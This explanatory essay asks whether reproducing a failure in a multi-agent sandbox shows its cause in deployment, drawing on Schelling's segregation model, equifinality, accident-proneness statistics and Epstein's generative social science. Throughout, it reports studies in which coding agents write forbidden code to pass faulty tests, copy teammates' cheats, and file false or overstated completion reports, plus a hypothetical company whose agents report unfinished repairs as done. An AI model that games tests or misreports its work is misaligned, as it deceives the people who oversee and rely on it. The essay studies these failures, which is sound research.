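# When reproducing a failure in simulation does not show what causes it in deployment

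## From a reproduced failure to a claim about its cause

Researchers often study a system they cannot easily experiment on, called the target system, by building a simulation of it. The target system may be a city, an economy or, in recent work on AI safety, a group of AI agents that a company has deployed. If the simulation fails in the same way as the target system did, that alone does not show that both failed for the same reason, because different mechanisms can produce the same outcome (equifinality). People tend to conclude that the reason is the same, and they may be right, but they need further evidence to show it. A mechanism here means the parts, their activities and their organisation that together produce a phenomenon.

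### Counters on a board

Much of the argument about what simulations can establish concerns agent-based models, in which many simulated agents follow rules and interact while the modeller observes the collective result. Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, lists their usual features: the program represents every individual separately, individuals interact mainly with their neighbours, each uses simple rules and local information, and no central controller directs them. Modellers use these models to test whether individual behaviour can produce a group-level pattern, and Epstein holds that nobody has explained a social pattern until they have produced it this way.

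The best-known example, from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), needs no computer. Schelling scattered 138 counters of two kinds at random over a board of 13 by 16 squares and left the other squares empty. A counter's neighbourhood is the eight squares around it. A counter counts as discontented if fewer than half of its neighbours are of its own kind, and it then moves to the nearest empty square where at least half would be. Each move changes the neighbourhoods around the old and new squares, so some contented counters become discontented and move too. The game stops when every counter is content.

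At the start, 43 counters were discontented. On average, 53% of the neighbours of one kind of counter were of its own kind, and 46% for the other. On one of the finished boards, these shares had risen to about five-sixths and four-fifths, and the proportion of counters with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from about 10% to about 40%. The rule did not require this separation, since an evenly mixed checkerboard pattern would have contented every counter away from the edges. *Thomas Schelling, methodological subversive* (Sethi, 2017) places the model among the earliest of its type, and economists still use it to guide research on real neighbourhoods.

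In Schelling's model, segregation was striking when counters needed half their neighbours to be like themselves and only slight when they needed about a third. A different rule, under which a counter needs three neighbours of its own kind and ignores the other kind, produced a board that was hard to tell from the original, with just over 75% like neighbours. Schelling therefore warned that one usually cannot infer individual motives from the collective pattern. The model also omits organised exclusion and sorting by income, both of which separate people by colour in American cities, and Schelling left open which process accounted for most of the separation. The board shows how fairly mild preferences could segregate a city, but only evidence from Chicago can show whether they did so there.

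### Agents without written rules

A multi-agent sandbox is a contained test environment in which several language-model agents interact. Each agent is a program in which a large language model, trained on a large amount of text, chooses the next step and carries it out by running commands, editing files or sending messages. On the surface, the sandbox looks much like an agent-based model, because both have many agents whose local interactions produce a collective result.

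In a classic agent-based model, someone writes the agents' behaviour into the program. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) gives the example of an economic agent explicitly instructed to buy a resource at a certain price and a certain level of need. In a sandbox, the researcher writes a prompt and the behaviour depends on how the trained model responds, so no line of the program specifies when an agent will copy a colleague or overstate its work.

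The prompt itself can be long and spread across several files. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents whose persona and operating instructions were stored in text files. The software fed these files to the model on every turn, and the agents could rewrite them. *Too Human to Model* (2025) argues that with such agents, the causal link between individual behaviour and the group's behaviour becomes unclear. Some designers compromise by limiting which decisions the model makes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats how to divide work between language models and written rules as a central design question. It describes a design in which the models make only strategic decisions, such as how to allocate investment, while rules handle the market and the scoring.

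An agent in a sandbox can run on the same model that runs in deployment, whereas a counter on the board only stands in for a household. A failure in the sandbox therefore looks less like an analogy and more like a sample of the real thing, which is probably a good part of why it is persuasive. But even when the model is the same, the prompts, tools, memory files, permissions and fellow agents may all differ from those in deployment.

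*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments in such a sandbox. Vaid gave coding agents programming problems that each had one faulty test. Only code written to trick that test could pass it, and the instructions forbade such code. When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code, labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Live teammates wrote the entries in that record, but in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat and so decided which agents would see one. Across ten comparisons, agents shown an accepted cheat broke the rule far more often than those who worked alone or had an empty record. This is good evidence that seeing the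 cheat caused the cheating in that setting.

### A group that reports unfinished work as done

Suppose a company runs a group of AI agents that repair faults in its software. Each agent takes a task from a queue, works on it and posts a completion report to a shared log. The reports are accurate for some months, but then the supervisors notice that more and more of them describe unfinished repairs as finished. A research team suspects that the agents are imitating one another. It builds a sandbox like Vaid's and plants one false report in the log with the label "accepted". The other agents then begin to file false reports too.

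The case is hypothetical, but its elements are common. Shapira and colleagues studied agents with email accounts, chat and persistent memory in a live laboratory setting, and saw several report a task complete when the state of the system contradicted the report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real sessions and looks for breakdowns that made a developer object. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that inaccurate self-reporting accounts for 22.58% of these breakdowns.

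### The tempting inference

With the sandbox result in hand, the research team is likely to reason as follows, where M stands for the mechanism, here imitation:

- The failure occurred in deployment.
- M produces the failure in the sandbox.
- Therefore M caused the failure in deployment.

The conclusion does not follow, and an example from philosophy helps to show what is missing. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagines experts who investigate a house fire and conclude that an electrical short-circuit caused it. They can say this even though an overturned oil stove could also have set the house on fire, and even though the short-circuit would not have done so without inflammable material nearby and the lack of a working sprinkler in the right spot. Mackie calls the short-circuit an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient", or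 an INUS condition, after the initials.

In symbols, let F be the failure, X the background conditions that M needs, and Y every other set of conditions that would be enough for F. Then

F occurs if and only if (M and X) or Y.

To say that M caused F on a particular occasion is, on this account, to make several claims at once: that M has this place in the formula, that M was present, that X was present too, and that nothing in Y was. The sandbox supports the claim about M's place in the formula. It is silent on the rest, which concern what was going on in the company's system at the time. (Language-model agents behave partly at random, so "enough" has to mean "enough to make the failure likely". This loosens the argument without changing its shape.)

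Mackie's experts also have an advantage that the research team lacks, in that they are examining the fire they want to explain. The research team has lit a second fire somewhere else. So the inference needs four further premises:

1. The failure in the sandbox and the failure in deployment are the same kind of event.
2. M was present in deployment.
3. The background conditions that M needs held in deployment.
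4. No rival mechanism did the work.

The failure in simulation may not be the same as the one in deployment, because "false completion report" is a loose label for several different events. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files and compared each final report with the files the agent had actually opened. When the review was incomplete, 52.8% of the reports claimed it was complete and another 27.5% didn't mention the gap. The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5 never stayed silent about a gap but claimed full coverage in 59% of its incomplete runs, while Grok-4.6 stayed silent in 65.9% and made the false claim in 9.8%. Yang and colleagues sort unfaithful claims into four categories (misreported observations, misattributed evidence, overstated task success and faulty technical explanations) with eleven subtypes. An agent that misreads a test result and an agent that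 copies a colleague's false report leave similar entries in the log, but only the copying resembles what happened in the sandbox. Vaid's 94% comes from agents that wrote forbidden code, which is a different failure from a false completion report.

Imitation may also have been absent from the deployment, because the company's agents might well post to the log without ever reading it. Even if the agents did copy one another, imitation would at best explain how the false reports spread, and the first one would need another explanation. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and leaves open how often one arises in deployed groups.

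Even if the agents read one another's reports, copying may be rare under their conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats as the other models in Vaid's study and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Warnings from honest agents had a much larger effect. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and 2 after a second. If the company's agents run on a different model, or if one of them regularly flags bad entries in the log, the sandbox result may hardly apply.

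Agents also make false reports when they have no teammates to copy, so other explanations are possible. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer-service agents that each dealt with a single simulated customer. In 616 of 1,730 failed tasks, the agent ended by claiming a success that had not happened. Smyth and colleagues put no pressure on their agents to mislead and still found misleading reports in 80.4% of incomplete reviews. They cite work suggesting that training can reward the appearance of success over success itself, and they note that an agent may pass on claims from its subagents (helpers to which it has delegated part of the work) without checking them. Vaid's own data point to another possible cause, the wording of the instructions. When agents worked alone and their instructions included one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests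 is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, even though the record they saw was empty. A manager at the company could have started the problem by adding a similar sentence to the prompt last month.

The mechanisms can also operate together. Some of the company's agents may be copying while others overstate their work unprompted, in which case imitation would explain only some of the reports. Schelling met the same difficulty with segregation, where personal preference, organised exclusion and income are hard to separate.

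### Three questions inside "we reproduced it"

When the research team says it has reproduced the failure, people may take this as an answer to any of three questions: whether the failure can happen, whether it happened this way in deployment, and what would prevent it.

A sandbox is well suited to testing whether something can happen, because one clear case is enough to show that it can. Shapira and colleagues make this point about demonstrating vulnerabilities in general. Vaid's experiments show that agents with honest instructions can pick up a violation from a teammate, and this holds whatever happened in any particular company.

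To find out whether imitation caused the false reports in this deployment, the team needs evidence from the deployment itself: which agents opened the log, what they saw there, and whether their false reports came before or after they opened it. More sandbox runs can't provide that evidence. They could raise the team's confidence that imitation is powerful from 90% to 99% even if the company's agents had never read one another's reports.

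The company can sometimes prevent a failure without knowing its cause. If it checks every report against the record of what the agent did, it will catch many false reports, whether they come from imitation, training or a careless prompt. Advani found that false claims of success made up 3% of failures in a telecom setting where the simulated customer could check the state of the system, compared with 45% and 47% in two settings without such a check. Advani adds that it would take more environments of this kind to show that the checking caused the difference.

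Conversely, correctly identifying the cause of a failure does not always show how to fix it. Schelling observed that abolishing income differences might not undo the segregation they had already caused. Similarly, a company could be right that its agents cheat by imitation, clear its log, and still see them cheat. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, although its record was empty. Among agents that had also found the first record empty, 32% cheated. Among fresh agents that took over with only their predecessor's notes, 39% did. The company would therefore probably have to restart its agents as well as clear the log.

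## Equifinality: different mechanisms, the same pattern

The research team's inference depended on the premise that no rival mechanism caused the failure. This premise is often hard to check because of equifinality, in which several mechanisms, or several settings of one mechanism, leave the same record.

Equifinality means that the function from mechanisms to observations is many-to-one. Let m be a candidate mechanism with all its settings fixed, and let g(m) be what an observer would record if m were at work, or a probability distribution over possible records if chance plays a part. Mechanisms m₁ and m₂ are equifinal with respect to that record if g(m₁) = g(m₂). Simulating m gives one g(m), but investigators who try to infer m from the record may find many mechanisms that fit. Because measurements contain errors, investigators in practice accept any mechanism whose output is close enough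 to the data, so the number of rivals also depends on what they count as close.

The biologist Hans Driesch introduced the term "equifinality", and Ludwig von Bertalanffy later built it into general systems theory, which looks for principles common to many kinds of systems. Both had living things in mind. A complete sea urchin larva can develop from a whole embryo or from half of an embryo that a biologist has divided early on, so the biologist cannot tell from the larva's form which it came from. Beven (2005) notes in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* that geomorphologists use the word for similar landforms that arise from different processes and histories.

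The hydrologist Beven brought the term "equifinality" into environmental modelling in 1993 and changed its meaning. Driesch's embryos take different routes to the same end, whereas Beven applies the term to the many models that fit a river's measurements acceptably well, even though the river turns rain into flow in only one way. Someone investigating a failure usually faces the same problem, because the failure happened in one way but several explanations fit the record.

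### Forty failures a day

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and an average of 40 fail each day. One possible cause is a shared fault, such as a bug in a tool they all use, which makes each agent fail independently with probability 0.004 each day. The expected number of daily failures is then 10,000 × 0.004 = 40.

Another possible cause is imitation. Four agents fail each day for reasons of their own, other agents copy them, and each failure leads to 0.9 more on average. (The number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent rare events.) The four starters lead to 3.6 further failures, those lead to 3.24, and so on:

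4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40.

A manager can't tell these explanations apart from the monthly average alone, but a few weeks of daily counts would be enough. Under the shared fault, the standard deviation of the daily counts is √(10,000 × 0.004 × 0.996), or about 6, so nearly every day brings between 25 and 55 failures. Under imitation, the counts vary more because some chains die out at once and others run on for a long time. The variance is 4 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9)³ = 3,600, which gives a standard deviation of 60.

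This works only if the probability of failure is the same every day. The tool may fail more under heavy traffic, so that the probability varies from day to day, with a mean of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.006. Because the probability can't go below zero, most days have few failures and a few days have many. A standard deviation of 0.006 in the probability gives a standard deviation of 60 in the expected daily count. Adding the chance variation within each day brings the total to √(3,600 + 39), which is still about 60. The fault and the imitation then have the same mean and standard deviation.

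The company could next block all messages between agents. If imitation causes the failures, the four starters would still fail, but no other agent could copy them, and the average would fall from 40 to 4. If the fault causes them, the average would stay at 40, because the fault does not travel by message.

| Mechanism | Mean failures a day | Standard deviation | Mean with messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
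| Shared fault, constant | 40 | 6 | 40 |
| Shared fault, varying from day to day | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Imitation, 4 starters, 0.9 copies each | 40 | 60 | 4 |
| Imitation, 20 starters, 0.5 copies each | 40 | 9 | 20 |

One day with few failures after the block would prove little. If the fault's rate follows a gamma distribution (a skewed curve over positive values), about 30% of days would have four or fewer failures even without the block, so the company would have to compare averages over several weeks. Both mechanisms might also contribute. If s agents fail initially and each failure causes R more, the total is s/(1 − R), and blocking messages reduces it to s. An average of 20 after the block would mean that copying had been doubling the number of failures, and the remaining 20 could well come from a shared fault.

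### Settings and structure

The two imitation rows in the table describe the same mechanism with different parameter values. Any values of s and R that satisfy s = 40(1 − R) give the same mean, which is equifinality of parameters. The varying fault and the imitation with four starters differ in how the agents affect one another, so they are an example of equifinality of structure.

If the company knows that its agents imitate each other, it can expect some benefit from restricting messages, even without knowing how strongly they imitate. But if it does not know whether they imitate each other at all, restricting messages may not help.

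In hydrology, Beven (2002), in *Towards a coherent philosophy for modelling the environment*, applies equifinality to both "structures and parameter sets" and describes modelling as an uncertain mapping from a real landscape to a space of possible models. A hydrological model has many adjustable parameters, such as how fast water moves through the soil. A modeller can try thousands of random combinations, score each one against the measurements, and plot the scores against one parameter at a time. If the data identified that parameter, the good scores would cluster around one value. Beven reports that for reasonably complex models, good fits commonly occur at parameter values far from those of the best fit. Models that represent a catchment's workings quite differently have also predicted its streamflow about equally well.

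Much equifinality comes from having too many parameters for the data. Testing another hypothesis about the soil requires representing another process, which adds parameters, often without new measurements to set them. Beven expects equifinality to remain even in a perfect model, because the rainfall data it uses and the flow data it has to match both contain errors.

Not all hydrologists accept this conclusion. A group at the University of Arizona also found many good fits, but looked for better ways to pick the optimal one. Beven objects that the apparent optimum can move when the calibration data change, and that the best available model may still be a bad one. The method he developed with Andrew Binley keeps every acceptable model and uses them all to make predictions. In forecasting tomorrow's river level, the dispute is mostly about how wide the error bars should be. It matters more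 when explaining why the river flooded, because a model that scores slightly below the best may imply a completely different cause.

Agent-based models have the same problem. In *Addressing equifinality in agent-based modeling*, Choi, Crooks and colleagues (2024) point out that coarse data can cause it, for example when pedestrian counts in large grid squares hide the differences between individual paths. They calibrate their pedestrian simulation against several kinds of data in turn.

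### Ideas that are easy to confuse with it

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a choice between theories when it does not settle which one to believe. Equifinality is a common reason for this, but mechanisms can be equifinal even when the cause is known. Mackie's short-circuit and overturned stove can both leave a house burnt down, so they are equifinal with respect to the ruins, even for a neighbour who watched the short-circuit start the fire. Some philosophers also argue that rival theories might agree on all the evidence anyone could ever collect. A claim of equifinality is much weaker because it concerns only a particular record.

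Statistical non-identifiability is stricter than equifinality in Beven's sense. Statisticians call two parameter values non-identifiable when they imply exactly the same probability distribution for the data, so that no amount of data of that kind could separate them. Beven also counts models as equifinal when they fit the data available so far about equally well. The constant fault and the imitation are equifinal in this looser sense if the company has only one day's count, because a count of 40 is compatible with both but a month of counts would separate them. Beven adds that modellers have usually treated non-identifiability as an obstacle to finding the one true model, whereas Beven sees having several acceptable models as part of modelling.

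Equifinality means that the same state can come about in different ways. Two calculators of the same make, for example, could have reached 12 by different sums. This differs from multiple realisability, which means that the same state can be made of different things, as when an abacus holds the number 12 in beads and a calculator holds it in electric charge.

In multifinality, the reverse of equifinality, one mechanism leads to several outcomes. In the imitation example with four starters, nobody copies the starters on about one day in 37, and the total is four. The total passes 200 about as often, with the same agents and settings. So neither a large outbreak nor a month without one would show that the agents had started or stopped imitating each other.

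### True and apparent contagion

Statisticians faced the same problem a century ago in records of disease and factory accidents. In *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, Greenwood and Yule (1920) asked whether workers who have several accidents are just unlucky. If all workers ran the same constant risk, the number of accidents per worker would follow a Poisson distribution. For a group of women who made six-inch shells over five weeks, that distribution predicted 406 with no accident and 8 with three or more, but the actual numbers were 447 and 26.

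Chance alone therefore did not explain the accidents, and Greenwood and Yule considered two other explanations. An accident might change a worker's later risk, or workers might differ in risk from the outset. They thought both probably happened, but only the second gave them a formula that was easy to use. They assumed that each worker had a constant accident rate and that these rates followed a gamma distribution across the workforce. This predicted 442 women with no accident and 21 with three or more, which was much closer to the records.

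The formula they arrived at is the negative binomial distribution. If μ is the average number of accidents and r describes how alike the workers are (a larger r means more alike), the probability that a worker has k accidents is

P(k) = [Γ(r + k) / (k! Γ(r))] × [r/(r + μ)]^r × [μ/(r + μ)]^k,

where Γ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. When r and μ are both 1 this becomes very simple: half the workers have no accident, a quarter have one, an eighth have two, and so on.

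Eggenberger and Pólya reached the same distribution in 1923 from the opposite assumption (recounted in Bensman, Daugherty and colleagues, 2014, *Power-law distributions, the h-index, and Google Scholar (GS) citations*). They modelled deaths from smallpox in Switzerland as draws from an urn with balls of two colours. Each drawn ball goes back with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to come up again. Feller (1943), in *On a general class of "contagious" distributions*, brought the two lines of work together. In Feller's terms, the urn shows true contagion, because each event changes the chance of the next, while the mixture of workers shows apparent contagion, because the events are independent and only the people differ. According to Bensman and colleagues, Feller pointed out that finding a negative binomial in the data doesn't show which process produced it.

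Greenwood and Yule also tried a model in which every accident raises the victim's risk and lowers everyone else's, an assumption they considered absurd for accidents. The model fitted the figures from one shell factory quite well, but they declined to treat this as evidence for the theory behind it.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman ran into the problem again in the early 1950s, while studying accidents among London bus drivers with Grace Bates. In *Some memorable incidents in probabilistic/statistical studies*, Neyman (1979) recalls the "little shock" of finding that the two mechanisms gave the same distribution for a year's accidents, when they had expected very different ones. Neyman's remedy was to count each driver's accidents in the following year as well.

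When r and μ both equal 1, the two explanations give the same first-year figures but different second-year ones. Suppose first that drivers differ only in proneness. Those with no accident in the first year will average 0.5 in the second, because a clean record is a sign of a low rate, and those with one accident will average 1. Now suppose instead that all drivers start alike and every accident adds to the risk of another. To produce the same first-year figures, drivers must start at about 0.69 accidents a year, and their rate must rise by another 0.69 with every accident. In the second year, those with a clean record will then average 1 and those with one accident will average 2.

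But Neyman's version of contagion also allowed experience to make drivers safer. Let a driver who has had n accidents after t years have a current rate of

(1 + n)/(1 + t).

Each accident still raises the risk, but time on the job now lowers it. The predictions for the second year become 0.5 and 1, exactly as under differing proneness. The two explanations also give the same predictions for the dates of all the accidents, however long they are recorded. Statisticians call this the Pólya–Lundberg process. *Pólya-Lundberg Process* describes it both as a mixture of people with different constant rates and as a limit of Eggenberger and Pólya's contagious urns. Neyman's remedy therefore works in general but fails when experience offsets the effect of accidents at exactly the right pace. An exact offset would be unlikely in a real bus company, but an approximate one could leave the two explanations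 too close to separate with the records available.

The forty failures come close to repeating this case. Under imitation at least four agents fail every day, whereas a fault with a gamma-distributed rate leaves about 13% of days with no failures, so a manager who watched for long enough could tell the two mechanisms apart. A small change to the imitation removes this difference. *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* (Coly, Yao and colleagues, 2016) describes another route to the negative binomial, from ecology, in which clusters of eggs appear at random and the number of larvae from each cluster follows a logarithmic distribution. If the number of starters varied like the number of clusters, and the sizes of the copying chains varied like the number of larvae per cluster, the daily totals would have practically the same distribution as under the varying fault.

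Coly and colleagues also list ordinary reasons counts may vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, including poor sampling, differences in age or occupation, and the weather. An uneven spread of failures is therefore weak evidence of contagion.

Research on contagion in networks provides a recent example. In a simple contagion, each infectious contact adds the same amount to a person's risk, so the risk rises linearly with the number of contacts. In a complex contagion it does not, for example because people adopt a habit only once several friends have done so. *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* (2026) shows how simple contagions can also produce the nonlinear pattern. One case involves two diseases that help each other spread. The more contacts a person has who carry one disease, the more likely it is that some of those contacts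 also carry the other, so the person's risk rises faster than the number of contacts.

Differences between people can have the same effect. Suppose each contact adds 0.1 to the risk for cautious people and 0.3 for susceptible ones. If 90% of the people with one contact are cautious and 90% of those with three contacts are susceptible, the average risk is 0.12 with one contact and 0.84 with three. Three contacts look seven times as dangerous as one, although for each person they are only three times as dangerous. *Emergent contagion complexity* (2026) describes a method meant to undo this mixing. It sorts the members of a network into groups that respond alike, estimates a separate curve for each group, and measures how far each curve departs from a straight line, accounting for uncertainty.

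### Searching for rival mechanisms

In these examples somebody had to think of the rival mechanism. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 2023) proposes having a computer search for rivals. The modeller fixes the pattern and uses evolutionary computing to find agent rules that produce it, instead of writing the rules and observing the result. The program generates many candidate rules, scores them, discards the poor ones, and makes new candidates by altering and recombining the rest.

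Schelling's model produces segregated neighbourhoods. One application, by Gunaratne and colleagues, searches instead for rules that produce stable mixed ones. The modellers chose the factors that a rule could include: the share of like neighbours, the average age of the neighbourhood, the distance from the agent's present home, a preference for isolation, the agent's past tendency to move, and how satisfied the neighbours were. They also decided how these factors could combine (as products or ratios, for instance), how to score the result, which evolutionary algorithm to use and when to stop. The score was an index of mixing with a maximum of one-third, and the search stopped after a set number of generations.

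Epstein reports the ten best rules. The best scores 0.305, close to the maximum, and is surprisingly short. It is the negative of the agent's tendency to move divided by the share of like neighbours. The next rule is far more complicated and scores 0.226. Two more reach about 0.18, the fifth gets 0.10, and the other five score below 0.08. The share of like neighbours, the single ingredient in Schelling's rule, which is famous for producing segregation, comes eighth on its own with 0.061.

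The ten rules do not explain mixed neighbourhoods equally well. One rule meets a cut-off of 0.3, four meet 0.17, and five meet 0.1. The ten are also less varied than their number suggests, since nine contain the share of like neighbours and several rearrange the same few terms. In another application, to alcohol consumption in New York State, the eight best rules ranged from one that used only the pleasure of drinking to one with square roots nested three deep. The evolutionary search had kept the pleasure term and added social norms and personal autonomy, and the more elaborate rules fitted better.

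Epstein concedes that nobody has a useful measure of the distance between two rules, so it is hard to tell whether a search has found a new mechanism or an old one written differently. The search can also use only the ingredients it is given. If the company with 40 failures a day ran a search in which its simulated agents couldn't read messages, it would never find imitation, however many rules it evolved. Still, a search can turn up rival mechanisms that no one on the team would have thought of, and Epstein doubts that a human designer would have written most of the ten. Epstein agrees that choosing between them takes new data about individuals or new experiments on them.

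### Equifinality relative to an observation

Epstein imagines a soprano and a perfect recording of the same soprano behind a screen. Listeners can't tell which is which, but anyone who walks round the screen can. Mechanisms are equifinal with respect to some observation, and another observation may separate them. If the investigators have a fixed list of candidates, adding an observation can shorten the list or leave it as it was, but can't lengthen it, because the survivors now have to match both records. (The list does grow when a modeller adds new processes to the model, which is Beven's complaint.)

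More data will not help to choose between rival mechanisms unless the mechanisms predict different results. Researchers had been killing samples of mice at set ages and recording which diseases each mouse had. In 1977 Peter Clifford showed that even a simplified model of how mice pass from health to one disease and then to another was not identifiable from these data. This was a second shock for Neyman, who had expected such rich data to reveal the process. The data gave the frequency of each combination of diseases at each age, but researchers could not observe what would have happened next to a mouse they had killed. Neyman wondered about taking blood from living mice instead, but worried that this might itself change the course of their illnesses.

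An intervention can distinguish between mechanisms when passive records cannot. In the bus driver example, proneness and contagion account for the records equally well, down to the date of every accident. Suppose the company prevents all accidents among a random half of these drivers in the first year, then withdraws the protection. If proneness is the explanation, both halves will average one accident per driver in the second year, because the protection did not change who was prone. If contagion is the explanation, the protected half will average 0.5, because those drivers have no earlier accidents to raise their risk.

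If the company with 10,000 agents did not want to stop all messages for weeks, it could divide the agents at random into two groups and block only the messages between them. If half of the copying had been between the groups, each failure would now lead to 0.45 more instead of 0.9. Under imitation, the total would then fall from 40 a day to 4/(1 − 0.45), or about 7, while under the shared fault it would stay at 40. A shared fault that varies from day to day would also make the two groups' daily counts rise and fall together, with a correlation of about 0.98. Under imitation, each group would have its own chains of copying, so a bad day in one group would not make a bad day in the other more likely. This test would not distinguish imitation from a corrupted file that agents pass to one another, since both spread by message. To tell those apart, the company would have to examine the contents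 of the messages.

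## What generating a pattern explains

When several mechanisms can produce the same record, simulating one of them can't show which one did. The simulation may still contribute to an explanation, and the best-known view of what it contributes is Epstein's, summed up in the motto "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it". To grow a pattern is to produce it in a simulation from the behaviour of individual agents.

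### Growing a pattern and explaining it

In logical notation the motto is

for every pattern x, not-G(x) implies not-E(x),

where G(x) means that someone has grown x and E(x) that someone has explained it.

Economists often explain a social pattern by showing that it is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Epstein objects that this shows why people would stay in the pattern but not how they got there. He wants a demonstration that agents with ordinary human limits could arrive at it by plausible rules and in a realistic time. *Inverse Generative Social Science* describes an experiment in which two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation played the prisoner's dilemma 100 times. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players knew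 the number of rounds, so the equilibrium was to defect every time, but one cooperated in 68% of the rounds and the other in 78%. If two mathematicians did not reason their way to the equilibrium, it is hard to believe that most people do.

The same standard excludes some accurate models. Equations for a whole population can reproduce the curve of an epidemic without representing individuals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists used such equations to estimate how many people needed a vaccine, but could not use them to work out how to persuade people to take it. Epstein argues that this required a model of how individuals decide.

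The motto does not require modellers to grow everything in a model. They may include a central bank, for example, without growing it from the behaviour of its founders. The model then leaves the bank unexplained, but this is not a fault, because if every part needed a generator, each generator would need one too, without end.

Epstein also rejects the converse, that growing a pattern in a simulation is enough to explain it. His example is Artificial Anasazi, a simulation of farming households in a valley of the American Southwest. If the simulated households reproduced the real settlement pattern by stumbling around backward and blindfolded, nobody would accept that behavior as the explanation. A mechanism that grows the pattern is therefore only a candidate explanation, and choosing between candidates takes further work.

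Epstein describes every simulation run as a strict deduction, in which the computer works out the consequences of initial conditions and rules. Even the random numbers usually come from a deterministic formula. A successful run proves that the pattern follows from the rules. But a valid deduction can start from false premises, and the run gives no reason to think real people follow the rules in the program.

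What a model explains by generating a pattern also depends on how the modeller describes the pattern. In one of Epstein's illustrations, three agents share six units of wealth in the proportions 3:2:1. There are six ways to assign the shares, and a model succeeds if it produces any of them. A model in which the hardest worker always gets three units would succeed, and so would one that assigns the shares at random. A record of who got what over several years would distinguish the two models, but the modeller's description of the pattern leaves that information out.

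The blindfolded households are easy to dismiss because everyone knows that people look where they are going. The research team investigating the false completion reports has a harder choice because imitation, a careless prompt and training that rewards the appearance of success are all plausible causes. Epstein's requirement that agents be plausible therefore rules out none of them.

### Explanations that grow nothing

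Epstein defends the motto itself, but the philosopher Daniel Little argues in *ABM fundamentalism* that social scientists explain many things without growing them. His main example is Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, which explains failures of dangerous technologies by the way organisations run them. Investigators in this tradition trace an accident back through the decisions that led to it, a method called process tracing, and then compare a few cases. They may find that maintenance was poorly supervised, or that people were discouraged from reporting unsafe conditions. Such work can also refute rival explanations, such as the claim that operator error causes most accidents. It uses no simulated agents, and Little doubts that an agent-based model could fully reproduce what it describes.

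Marchionni and Ylikoski, in *Generative Explanation and Individualism in Agent-Based Simulation*, point out that people explained social phenomena before agent-based simulations existed. Some explanations also do not depend on anyone's behaviour. The philosopher Marc Lange gives the example that nobody can divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by 3. Simulating the children would add nothing to that explanation.

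Little goes further in *Generativism* and argues that agent-based models seem unable to represent central coordination, as in the audit of a large corporation or the singing of a choir. This is probably too strong. In 2005 Epstein listed the absence of a central controller among the usual features of these models, but the 2023 account allows modellers to include institutions as agents, and a simulated audit could include a head auditor.

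Little quotes an earlier version of the motto that is easier to defend: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." Perrow could be right that bad supervision causes accidents without explaining how hundreds of small decisions by supervisors and mechanics combine to produce an accident. Agent-based models are meant to show how they combine, but a modeller can sometimes do this without a computer, as with the one-line geometric series for the 40 failures a day.

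The motto therefore seems too strong as a rule for every explanation. If the company found that its false reports began the day a manager edited the prompt, and only among agents that received the edit, it would have a good explanation without simulating anything.

### How possibly and how actually

Philosophers distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe how something could have come about, from how-actually explanations, which describe how it did and are supported by evidence. A simulation that only generates a pattern provides at most a how-possibly explanation.

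William Dray introduced how-possibly explanations in a 1957 book on explanation in history. As Bokulich (2017) recounts in *Models and Explanation*, Dray was thinking of events that seem impossible. For Dray, the explanation is complete once it removes the surprise. In this sense, Schelling's board is a complete answer to someone who believes that a city can't become segregated unless its residents are strongly prejudiced.

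Robert Brandon, writing about evolutionary biology in 1990, saw how-possibly explanations as unfinished. They contain conditions that the biologist has only guessed at. As evidence for these conditions accumulates, the explanation moves along a continuum until biologists count it as how-actually. Pearson (2018), in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, lists the five kinds of evidence that Brandon requires before an explanation of a trait as an adaptation is complete:

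- evidence that natural selection acted on the trait
- an ecological reason why it did
- evidence that offspring inherit the trait
- information about the population's structure, such as how genes flowed between its parts
- evidence of which version of the trait came first

A biologist who has only some of these knows how the trait may have arisen.

Patrick Forber sides with Dray. He thinks some how-possibly explanations are complete once they show that an outcome is consistent with a given body of information. Pearson also thinks that some are complete, depending on what the person asking wanted to know. The disagreement makes little practical difference to the research team, because on either view a how-possibly explanation leaves open what happened in the company's system.

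*How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes showing that something is possible from explaining how it is possible. If the team watched its agents file false reports but did not know why they did so, it would have shown only that such reports can occur.

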